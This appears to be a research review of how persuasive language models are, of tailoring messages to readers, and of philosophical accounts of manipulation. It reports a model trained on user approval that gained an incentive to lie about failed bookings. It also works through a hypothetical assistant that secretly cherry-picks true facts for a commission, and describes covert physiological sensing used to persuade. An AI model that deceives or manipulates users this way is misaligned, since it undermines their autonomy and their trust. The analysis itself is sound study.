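One way to tell is to check how long the effect lasts, because under the two-route models, opinions formed by weighing arguments should last longer than those based on a cue. Five to ten months later, the language models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the change did not last, but the language models' effect did not shrink by a larger proportion than the humans'. This doesn't support the idea that the language models merely overwhelmed people, but it doesn't rule it out either.

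### Getting people to give money

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The model had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to the model and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

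The result shows that the models' advantage extends beyond stated opinions, but not that information was the reason. Participants rated the model higher than the canvassers on all seven tactics they were asked about. The largest gap was for helping people plan how they would act (15.0 points), compared with 10.3 points for facts about the charity's impact. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which information-dense conversations were less effective than others at getting people to take political action. A persuader who wants a signature or a payment may therefore need something other than a long list of facts.

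### Moral language, warmth and agreement

Earlier research tried to explain the models' persuasiveness by their style. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models Are as Persuasive as Humans, but How?*, found that arguments by language models were more complex than human ones and used more moral language, but did not differ significantly in emotional content. The models of that time were about as persuasive as people, so these differences in style can't explain an advantage that only later models have shown. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing directly and found that it did worse than the plain instruction.

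Models also tend to be agreeable. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 agreed with people more often than human persuaders did and exchanged more pleasantries. People also found its conversations more pleasant. But GPT-4 also wrote four times as many sentences, made more arguments and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. Any of these behaviors could have made it persuasive. The human persuaders were better at asking questions.

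Dönmez and Falenska (2026) examined this warmth more closely in *I understand your perspective*. They drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, in which people reach agreement by building trust and mutual understanding as well as by exchanging information. They had three older models reply to posts from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum and used classifiers to detect nine social signals, such as trust, support, similarity and knowledge.

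Nearly all the models' replies signalled trust, often by opening with a phrase like the one in the paper's title. Human replies that had changed the poster's mind seldom did. Compared with unsuccessful human replies, these successful ones had 84 per cent higher odds of conveying knowledge and 58 per cent higher odds of signalling similarity to the poster. The models' replies had 47 per cent lower odds of conveying knowledge than the successful human replies, and 39 per cent lower odds of signalling similarity.

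Raters found GPT-3.5 persuasive, even though the models should have been poor persuaders by that standard. They compared 100 of its replies with human replies that had changed someone's mind, and in 83 cases they thought the model's reply was more likely to do so. Their preference was much the same whether the human reply relied on trust or on knowledge.

This is evidence that people like how models write, but not that the style changes minds. The raters were guessing about someone else's opinion, and the human replies had already persuaded someone, while the model's replies were never tested that way. GPT-3.5 is also several years old, and nobody had told it to use facts. Newer models told to do so probably convey much more knowledge.

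An earlier study had credited a model's advantage partly to strong amplifiers, so Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether confident wording explained the models' lead over people. In the 2026 experiments, the models used fewer amplifiers and fewer hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' lead.

### People argue back less with a machine

A persuader's success also depends on what the other person does. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino ran with S. Jung, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view.

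People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that a machine can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people said AI couldn't hold a real opinion or had a position fixed in advance. Someone who sees no chance of persuading the other side has less reason to defend their own view, and so thinks of fewer objections.

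This effect can occur even when the text is identical, unlike the effects of the determinants on Duerr and Gloor's list. The finding also conflicts with the common assumption that telling people they are talking to an AI will protect them. But it comes from low-stakes questions, and people may be harder to persuade about politics or their savings than about their exercise routine.

If people argue back less when they think they are talking to a model, that could explain part of the models' lead over people. It can't explain why one instruction beat another in the 2025 experiments, since a model was the persuader in every case. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants who their partner was, but an instant reply of 300 words strongly suggests a model. When the models had to write short, slow messages, participants rated them 7.5 points more human-like. Participants may then have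 argued back more, in which case the models lost some of their lead for a reason unrelated to the number of claims. Long, rapid replies also give people less chance to think of objections, whoever they think their partner is. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the number of claims while keeping length, speed and the partner's apparent identity the same.

### How much the classic cues explain

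Of the benevolence cues, exemplification fits these results best. A case used as evidence, such as the maternity ward that ran short of blood, is also a claim that can be fact-checked, so models told to give facts may use many examples. Social proof and moral appeals added nothing on average or made the models less persuasive. The experiments included no instruction to use scarcity or lexical overlap. Models given the plain instruction could use any cue, so the experiments can't show how persuasive a model would be without any of them.

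These results may not carry over to other kinds of persuasion. In most of these experiments, strangers discussed public policy, typically for 9 to 14 minutes, and the participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. People can argue about policy with facts, which may favour information over other strategies.

Selling is different, because a customer may already want the product and only be putting off the purchase, so a deadline could persuade them more than another ten facts would. Most of the research on scarcity comes from shopping. The donation experiment is the closest of these to a sale, but it involved at most £1, which participants had only just received.

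Scams differ even more. The average change of opinion is the wrong measure for them, because a model could persuade almost no one and still make a large profit from a few victims out of thousands. Swindlers also rely on urgency and a false identity, neither of which these experiments tested.

A companion chatbot is familiar to its user. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from people we know can be unusually effective, and that nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effects of a single one. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening may come to believe that it cares about them. This belief, called perceived goodwill, has little time to develop in one short conversation with a stranger.

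## Does tailoring a text to its reader make it more persuasive?

Tailoring a text to its reader seems to make it only slightly more persuasive. People tend to prefer messages that fit their personality, but a good message written for everyone changes their opinions about as much. A message tailored to the wrong kind of reader can do worse. Responding to what someone says during a conversation may help more, but nobody has separated its effect from the other advantages of conversation.

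Tailoring, or personalization, means changing a message based on data about the individual reader. Political campaigns call it microtargeting. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes messages that only signal that they are meant for the reader from messages whose content suits the reader. The experiments described here mostly concern content.

### Three steps that can each fail

To tailor a text, a persuader must infer something about the reader, know which message suits people like that, and write that message. For example, a gym trying to recruit someone might use their social media posts to guess whether they are outgoing. It would then need to know whether people like that would rather hear about group classes or quiet hours, and write a good advertisement about that.

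Imagine that half of all readers are outgoing and half are not, and that each type prefers a different advertisement. The right advertisement is 2 points more persuasive than a generic one, and the wrong one is 2 points less persuasive. Let p be the chance that the gym guesses a reader's type correctly, and q the chance that it is right about which advertisement suits that type. If it makes both mistakes, they cancel out and the reader gets the right advertisement by luck. Then

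average gain over the generic advertisement = 2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

| Guesses the reader's type correctly (p) | Right about what suits that type (q) | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 80% | 100% | 1.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.24 |
| 50% | any | 0 |

If each step is right 80 per cent of the time, only about a third of the possible gain remains. If the writer then conveys only half of the intended difference, that gain falls from 0.72 points to 0.36.

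A mismatched message may also reduce persuasion by more than a matched one increases it, as some of the research on moral frames suggests. If the wrong advertisement loses 3 points instead of 2, while the right one still gains 2, a gym that knows exactly what each type prefers but guesses the type correctly only 60 per cent of the time gains nothing on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0).

### What people's writing reveals about them

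Psychologists commonly describe personality by the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In 2015 Gregory Park and colleagues trained a program to predict these traits from the Facebook posts of 66,732 people who had also filled in a personality questionnaire. Its predictions for users outside the training data correlated at roughly 0.4 with their questionnaire scores.

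Language models can infer personality from text without training on labelled examples. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Peters and Matz that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer the Big Five from Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. In their own experiment, Matšenas and colleagues had a model hold 20 short chats with each of 33 people, asking, for example, where they would like to travel and why. A second model then scored their personalities from the transcripts. The correlations between its scores and those from a questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

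These figures are very imprecise because they come from only 33 people. The true correlation behind the 0.38 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers had also written the questions to bring out personality, so an ordinary chat of the same length would probably reveal less.

We can translate these correlations into the p of the gym example. If inferred and true scores are normally distributed, the chance of placing someone on the correct side of the average is

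p = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If inferred scores on a trait have a correlation of 0.3 with people's actual scores, a guess about whether someone is above or below average will be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.4 raises this to 63 per cent, and 0.58 to 70 per cent. A persuader can do better by tailoring only to people whose posts strongly suggest a high or low score. But this requires knowing which inferences to trust, and Matšenas and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

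Models can also infer demographic facts. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes research in which they inferred location, age, income and sex from ordinary text. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model used the advertisements people had seen to predict their age bracket. It was right 41 per cent of the time, twice as often as always choosing the most common bracket would be. In another comparison, it predicted people's party preference correctly 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for human guessers. It predicted income poorly.

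A chatbot that someone uses every day may learn much more than this, because revealing details accumulate over repeated conversations (*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 2026). A persuader can also buy data or ask the reader instead of inferring traits from text. Most experiments on tailoring take people's traits from a questionnaire, so their results show what tailoring can achieve when the persuader has unusually good information.

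### Regulatory fit and other kinds of matching

Regulatory fit, one of Duerr and Gloor's benevolence cues, is a simple case of matching. It builds on the psychologist Tory Higgins's distinction between people who mainly pursue good outcomes (a promotion focus) and people who mainly try to prevent bad ones (a prevention focus). A message encouraging people to walk could take two forms:

- Gain version: "Walk for half an hour a day and you'll have more energy for your grandchildren."
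- Loss version: "Without half an hour's walk a day, you'll have less energy for your grandchildren."

The gain version should work better on a promotion-focused grandparent and the loss version on a prevention-focused one. These opposite preferences would cancel out on average, which might help explain why O'Keefe and Hoeken found almost no average difference between stressing gains and stressing losses.

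Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, note that earlier studies had found a benefit from regulatory fit, especially for health messages. They tested this by having ChatGPT write exercise messages for each focus. Among 192 people, a person's focus only weakly predicted which message they preferred, and the result was not significant (β = 0.12, p = .125). Here β is the change in preference, in standard deviations, when the trait rises by one standard deviation.

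Research on personality has produced clearer results. In 2012, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen asked 324 people to rate advertisements for a phone, each written to appeal to one of the Big Five traits. People who scored higher on a trait generally rated its advertisement higher. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found something similar when 440 people, and then another 804, rated real political advertisements from Facebook. People found an advertisement more persuasive the more closely its appeal matched their level of openness.

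Zarouali and colleagues (2020) also included the step of inferring readers' personality. A program estimated how extraverted people were from their own writing, and the researchers then showed them a political advertisement that either matched the estimate or didn't. The matching advertisements were more persuasive.

The largest review, by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022), covers 702 experimental tests of matching messages to people's motives, such as their goals and values. *Meta-analysis*, an article on how psychologists use such reviews, describes messages tailored to their recipients as more effective, but warns that average effects like this vary considerably between contexts. Matz and colleagues mention an argument that methodological choices partly explain why matching effects look so strong.

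It is less clear why matching works. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* suggests that a matched message seems more relevant and makes readers think about themselves. The two-route models predict that readers will then weigh the arguments more carefully. If so, tailoring would help a persuader with strong arguments and could hurt one with weak arguments. Repeating a reader's vocabulary and appealing to their moral values are also forms of matching, and the evidence for both is mixed.

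### Tailored messages by language models

Matz and colleagues used language models for the third step, writing the text. Their experiments had 1,788 participants and covered advertisements, exercise messages and appeals for action on climate change. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant. The effects were most consistent for the personality traits openness and extraversion, and absent for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no significant difference.

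Most of these tests measured how persuasive a message seemed. In several, people saw an advertisement aimed at extraverts beside one aimed at introverts and said which was more effective, so the contrast was obvious. In a stricter, preregistered test, each of 320 people saw only one version. Matching the message to the person still raised the ratings (β = 0.25 for a phone advertisement and 0.23 for a political speech), but it had no significant effect on how much people said they would pay or donate.

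In the last experiment, each of 297 people saw a generic advertisement and one tailored to their most distinctive trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the tailored advertisement first were willing to pay $117 more than those who saw the generic one first. The difference for trainers was not significant.

The researchers originally planned to give ChatGPT each person's whole profile, but dropped the idea because ChatGPT wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for a person who had all of them. Newer models may write better, but this shows how tailoring can fail even when the persuader knows the reader well.

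Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured people's opinions instead. They had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages using up to nine or so facts about each reader, such as age, sex, education and party. Other people read a generic message, or one tailored to facts that were wrong for them. The table gives each message's effect in percentage points, compared with a control group:

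| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to the wrong reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages were no more persuasive than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they were significantly less persuasive. Each additional fact used about the reader added only 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .20).

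Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for why tailoring did not clearly help. The best arguments for these policies may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may have been right about each group's typical view but written for a stereotype, which would put off many of the group's members. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

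### What 64.4 per cent and 81.2 per cent mean

The most widely quoted figures on personalized AI persuasion come from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate's proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

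The 81.2 per cent is an increase in *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side than people who debated a human without such data. Suppose 40 per cent of people would reach some level of agreement after debating a human. The odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.2 per cent gives 1.21, so about 55 per cent would reach that level, not the 72 per cent you would get by raising the 40 per cent itself by 81.2 per cent.

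The 64.4 per cent expresses the same result in another way:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

If we compare debates against personalized GPT-4 with debates against humans, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Chance would give 50 per cent. The figure is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded, although Dalmiere and colleagues call it a "success rate".

Neither figure isolates the effect of personalization, because both compare a model that had data with people who had none. When GPT-4 had data, the odds were 48.7 per cent higher than when it had none, but the confidence interval ran from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent (p = .07). The article originally reported this difference as significant (p = .04). In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) attribute that result to a calculation error and say the comparison can't establish an advantage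 for personalization. Human debaters with personal data did no better than those without it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Studies disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different things. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts' correctly tailored message was 4.7 points more persuasive than the wrongly tailored one, but 2.8 points less persuasive than the generic one. An experiment without a generic message would have found a large benefit from matching. Most of the personality experiments had no generic message, including all but the last of Matz and colleagues'. As with moral frames, a matched message may be more persuasive than a mismatched one without being more persuasive than a good message written for everyone.

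The choice of outcome matters too, because ratings of a message can rise when opinions and spending do not.

Researchers also disagree on which data about readers should make tailoring work. Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts when rich psychological characteristics were needed. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that age, race, gender and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data. Personality may be a better basis for tailoring in principle, but a campaign would have to infer it. If the inferred scores correlated at 0.3 with the real ones, the campaign would put 40 per cent of readers on the wrong side of the average.

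The three studies of opinions conflict less than their headline results suggest, because a small gain from personalization would fit all of them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' large 2025 experiments on British politics, personalization added 0.43 points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Only this study was large enough to detect such a small gain. Hackenburg and Margetts' result, judging by its p-value, is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.9. The interval in Salvi and colleagues' comparison is wide enough to include a very small benefit.

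Tailoring to the reader produced a real but small gain of 0.43 points. In the same experiments, instructing a model to use facts and evidence added more than five times as much.

### When the persuader misjudges the reader

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested tailoring with real donations. They gave people a 10-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a social media post written by a person or by GPT-4.5. The posts were either generic, tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

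In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more in donations than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts and 11.0 per cent for falsely tailored ones. The gain from correct tailoring was about a quarter of a cent per post.

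False tailoring lowered people's opinion of the posts more when a model had written them. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's generic and correctly tailored posts at 4.94 and 4.93 on a seven-point scale, and its falsely tailored ones at 4.55. For the human-written posts, tailoring made no significant difference to these ratings. Perhaps the model tailored its posts more heavily, which would make mistakes more noticeable. But the false tailoring reversed nearly every characteristic of the reader, so getting only the reader's age wrong would probably do less harm.

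### Demographics, stated reasons and live responses

Tailoring by demographics has the weakest support relative to the attention it gets. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit, Salvi and colleagues got an inconclusive result, and Caffier and colleagues found a small gain in donations in one of two experiments.

A persuader can instead respond to the reasons people give for their opinions. This seems more promising because two people of the same age and party may oppose a sugar tax for different reasons. One may worry about its cost to poor families, while the other may dislike government interference. In the first of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the personalized models received each participant's initial rating and their explanation of it in their own words. In the later experiments, the researchers added facts such as age, education and party, and used all this data to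 train the persuading model or the reward model that chose its replies. All three ways of personalizing had similarly small effects.

However, participants could explain their views during the conversation, so the models without these data could still respond to those views. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing a person's views in advance, which may be much less than the value of responding to them at all. Caffier and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which personalized conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effects lasted two months. The experiment shows that such conversations can work, but not how much the personalization contributed.

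The third way to tailor a text is to adapt to the person's responses during a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation moved opinion 3 to 4 points more than a single message from the same model. This is the largest effect that might come from tailoring, but a conversation also takes longer and contains more arguments. A smaller study by Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction.

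Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested whether a chatbot could also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. Their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received these measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. Participants learned about this only after the first two conversations.

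While the sensing was secret, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

These effects are surprisingly large, and with 24 people they may well be overestimates. Wei and colleagues also introduced the measurements and the instructions together, so either could have caused the effects. In a pilot study, judges nearly always noticed emotional adaptation when the model had both, but only 15 per cent of the time when it had the instructions alone. The measurements therefore changed what the model wrote, but this doesn't show that responding to a person's body made it more persuasive. The adaptive chatbot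 also asked fewer questions, which could have made it sound more confident. Giving the model the same instructions but another person's measurements would help separate these explanations.

The same approach could show how much of the persuasive effect of ordinary conversation comes from tailoring. Researchers could compare two models, one that answers each participant's points and one that gives equally long and factual replies without seeing what the participant wrote.

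## When does using these determinants become manipulation?

Any determinant, such as a deadline, an example or a moral appeal, can inform or manipulate a reader, depending on whether it is true, what the persuader hides and why the persuader chose it. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters most, and each of the main definitions of manipulation has counterexamples. With language models, the hardest case to judge is a text made up of true sentences that the model chose for their effect on one particular reader.

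### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses to steer their decisions. One of its examples is Uber's app, which told drivers who tried to stop work that they were close to an earnings target, such as $10 short of $330. The message exploits people's tendency to fixate on goals. It could be manipulative even if the figure was accurate, because manipulation under this definition doesn't require a false belief.

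But some manipulation is not hidden. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Even if she sees exactly what he is doing, it still seems manipulative. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to stay hidden, a salesman's trick would no longer be manipulation when a car buyer happened to see through it. That seems wrong, because the salesman did the same thing either way.

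Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, the idea covers subliminal advertising (if that worked as people imagine) but not guilt trips or peer pressure, because their targets still think about what to do. If it instead means any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, it includes dressing up for a job interview and showing smokers pictures of diseased lungs, which few people would call manipulative.

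The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something unimportant. This account is useful for judging texts because it covers misleading emphasis as well as lies. Nagging is a counterexample, because a teenager who asks for a new phone every day until the parents give in hasn't tricked them into anything. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to say that such pressure makes people act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. However, parents who buy the phone to get some peace may be judging sensibly.

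Noggle's account also raises the question of whose ideals count. If the manipulator's ideals count, a conspiracy theorist who sincerely believes a frightening story doesn't manipulate anyone by spreading it. But under an objective standard, an honest teacher who repeats an error might be manipulating students.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. One test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. The guilt-tripping father probably would have, but so would a baker who lets the smell of bread drift into the street to attract customers, which is a problem for the account. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling counts as manipulative, and replies that manipulation isn't always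 wrong. This is consistent, but it means that calling something manipulation is no longer a criticism in itself.

Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has, such as exploiting weaknesses or lacking transparency. This is probably the most practical approach to judging a text, because a reader can check which features are present without first settling the definition.

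### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

These accounts mostly refer to what a manipulator intends or cares about, but it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) break the problem into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward during training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this is not a claim that the system has a mind, and that its designers remain responsible for it.

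One proposed test of intent is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. An incentive to mislead is weaker evidence of intent. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' approval, which gave it an incentive to lie about failed bookings, but this doesn't show that it planned to mislead anyone.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four parts into a definition, because each causes problems. A definition that left out intent would count a system as a manipulator if it tried something harmful once, at random. Requiring harm would exclude some cases that benefit people, such as making organ donation the default so that inertia keeps donors registered. Requiring neither harm nor covertness would make all deliberate influence manipulative, even when a program orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

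El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, avoid the question of intent by judging what a system writes. In their definition, an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and rules of thumb, or by misrepresenting information.
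3. It does so in ways likely to damage people's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

They separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Rational persuasion can have a terrible outcome, for instance if it convinces someone to feed a child a healthy meal that the child is allergic to. Manipulation damages a person's ability to decide even when the outcome is good.

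Text can misrepresent information and make the reader's decision worse without being manipulative. If a model confidently states the wrong dose of a drug, most people would call that an honest mistake, not manipulation. The distinction matters less to a developer, who has to find and fix such outputs whatever caused them.

Klenk suggests that machines may be unable to avoid manipulation, because a machine that can't understand reasons can't aim to reveal them. This argument relied on the limits of 2021 systems. Today's models can discuss reasons at length, but a model that can state a reason doesn't necessarily choose its words because they express one. The argument also has a gap, because Klenk defines a manipulator as aiming to change the other person, so a system with no aims could not manipulate anybody, although the company or campaign that deploys it could.

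### Five pairs of cases

Each row of this table shows one determinant used in two ways.

| Determinant | Less manipulative | More manipulative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarcity | "Two left" when two are left | "Two left" when the warehouse is full |
| Exemplification | A patient whose recovery was typical | A patient whose bad result was rare, presented without saying so |
| Hedge | "I think" from a writer who has doubts | "I think" from a writer who is certain but wants to seem humble |
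| Moral appeal | An appeal to loyalty by someone who values loyalty | The same appeal by someone who selected it only because the reader values loyalty |
| Lexical overlap | "I'll use your words, so you can check that I've understood" | Silent copying of the reader's words in order to be liked |

The false "two left" notice is manipulative on nearly any account, while the true one usually isn't. But some online shops generate these numbers at random, so a notice is sometimes accurate by chance. On Klenk's account, that notice is still manipulative, because the shop would have shown it even if it were false. On El-Sayed and colleagues' account, it is hard to object to, because it doesn't misrepresent the stock.

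The unusual patient's case, like the story of Ruth's failed knee operation, can be true and still mislead. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that persuasive systems can use. A writer can reduce the problem by also saying how many patients did well.

A hedge reads the same whether the writer is expressing doubt or has another reason for using it. For a language model, error rates give indirect evidence of which it is. If the model's hedged answers are wrong no more often than its unhedged ones, the hedges don't indicate doubt.

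Moral appeals are the most disputed case. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed that democratic persuaders should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. That would rule out much moral reframing, such as an appeal to loyalty by a liberal who cares little for it. This seems too strict, because an atheist who reminds a Christian friend that Christianity teaches forgiveness is pointing to a reason the friend has, and isn't hiding anything if the friend knows about the atheism. The appeal becomes more troubling when the persuader pretends to share the value. A language model has no obvious moral convictions of its own, so Dowding's rule must either forbid it all moral appeals or apply to whoever gives it instructions.

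Secretly echoing a reader's words to be liked is manipulative on the hidden-influence account if it works, because the reader doesn't notice it and liking the writer has no bearing on whether a claim is true. But the best-controlled experiments found that copying people's words didn't make them like the copier more. If that's right, the copier has only attempted manipulation. Secrecy isn't always a bad sign, either, since a doctor who quietly switches from "diuretics" to "water tablets" is only trying to be understood.

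### When every sentence is true

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the common distinction that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. True statements can be used to do either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about real, recent plane crashes to stop them boarding a flight.

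Suppose that a homeowner asks an assistant whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump. There are twenty relevant facts, ten on each side, all independent and equally strong. Each fact in favour multiplies the odds that the heat pump is the better choice by 1.5, and each fact against divides them by 1.5. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and learns all twenty facts stays at 50 per cent. But the assistant's owner earns a commission on heat pumps, so the assistant picks the five favourable facts most likely to sway this homeowner, who worries about fuel prices. If the homeowner takes those five as a fair sample, then

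odds = 1 × 1.5⁵ = 7.6

which is a probability of 88 per cent. Had the homeowner known how the assistant chose the facts, they would have learned much less from them, because a seller can usually find five good things to say about a product.

The argument that this is manipulation has four premises:

1. The assistant chose each sentence because it predicted that the sentence would move this reader towards the heat pump.
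2. It would have made the same choice even if the selection gave the reader a distorted picture.
3. The reader believes that the assistant chose the sentences to help them decide, and can't easily find out otherwise.
4. Steering people with such a selection while they hold that false belief is manipulation.

It follows that the assistant manipulates the reader without writing anything false.

The first premise holds by design when a reward model picks the most persuasive reply, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. The second premise holds unless developers also reward balance. Five good reasons from the same side can still mislead, as the homeowner's case shows, even though selecting single sentences for their effect on careful readers may be the same as selecting good reasons.

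The third premise is false for open advocacy. Readers know that a campaign leaflet or a barrister's speech is one-sided, and can take that into account. They have less reason to do so with an assistant they asked for advice.

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the account. Susser and colleagues would object that the influence is hidden, and Noggle would object that the reader ends up with an unjustified belief. Klenk's account is less clear, because each sentence reveals a reason for buying a heat pump, and the account doesn't require the persuader to reveal the reasons against. The assistant is careless in Klenk's sense only if it would also have used facts that were no reason to buy one, as long as they worked. A system trained only on how well it persuades would probably use such facts.

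The main reply is that all good teaching adapts to its audience. A chemistry teacher picks the examples that will work with a particular class, leaves out complications, and knows in advance what the students should conclude. El-Sayed and colleagues even think a persuader may have a duty to fit rational arguments to the listener. They think an argument in technical language that the listener can't follow is not rational persuasion.

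This reply shows that the first premise isn't enough, because it is true of the teacher too, though the other premises are not. A good teacher who found that an example convinced students for the wrong reason would stop using it. The teacher could also tell the class why they chose the example without making it less convincing. An assistant that admitted, "I earn a commission, and I left out ten facts against," would lose much of its influence. Some teaching fails these tests, such as a history course that leaves out everything that makes the students' own country look bad, and people call that manipulative.

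Another reply is that some selection is unavoidable because nobody can say everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of deliberate framing with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

The argument therefore holds against an assistant that poses as an adviser while serving an undisclosed goal, but not against tailoring or selection in general. A developer could test for this by later showing readers the facts the assistant left out. If many of them changed their minds back, the original selection of facts had misled them.

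### An experiment with manipulative assistants

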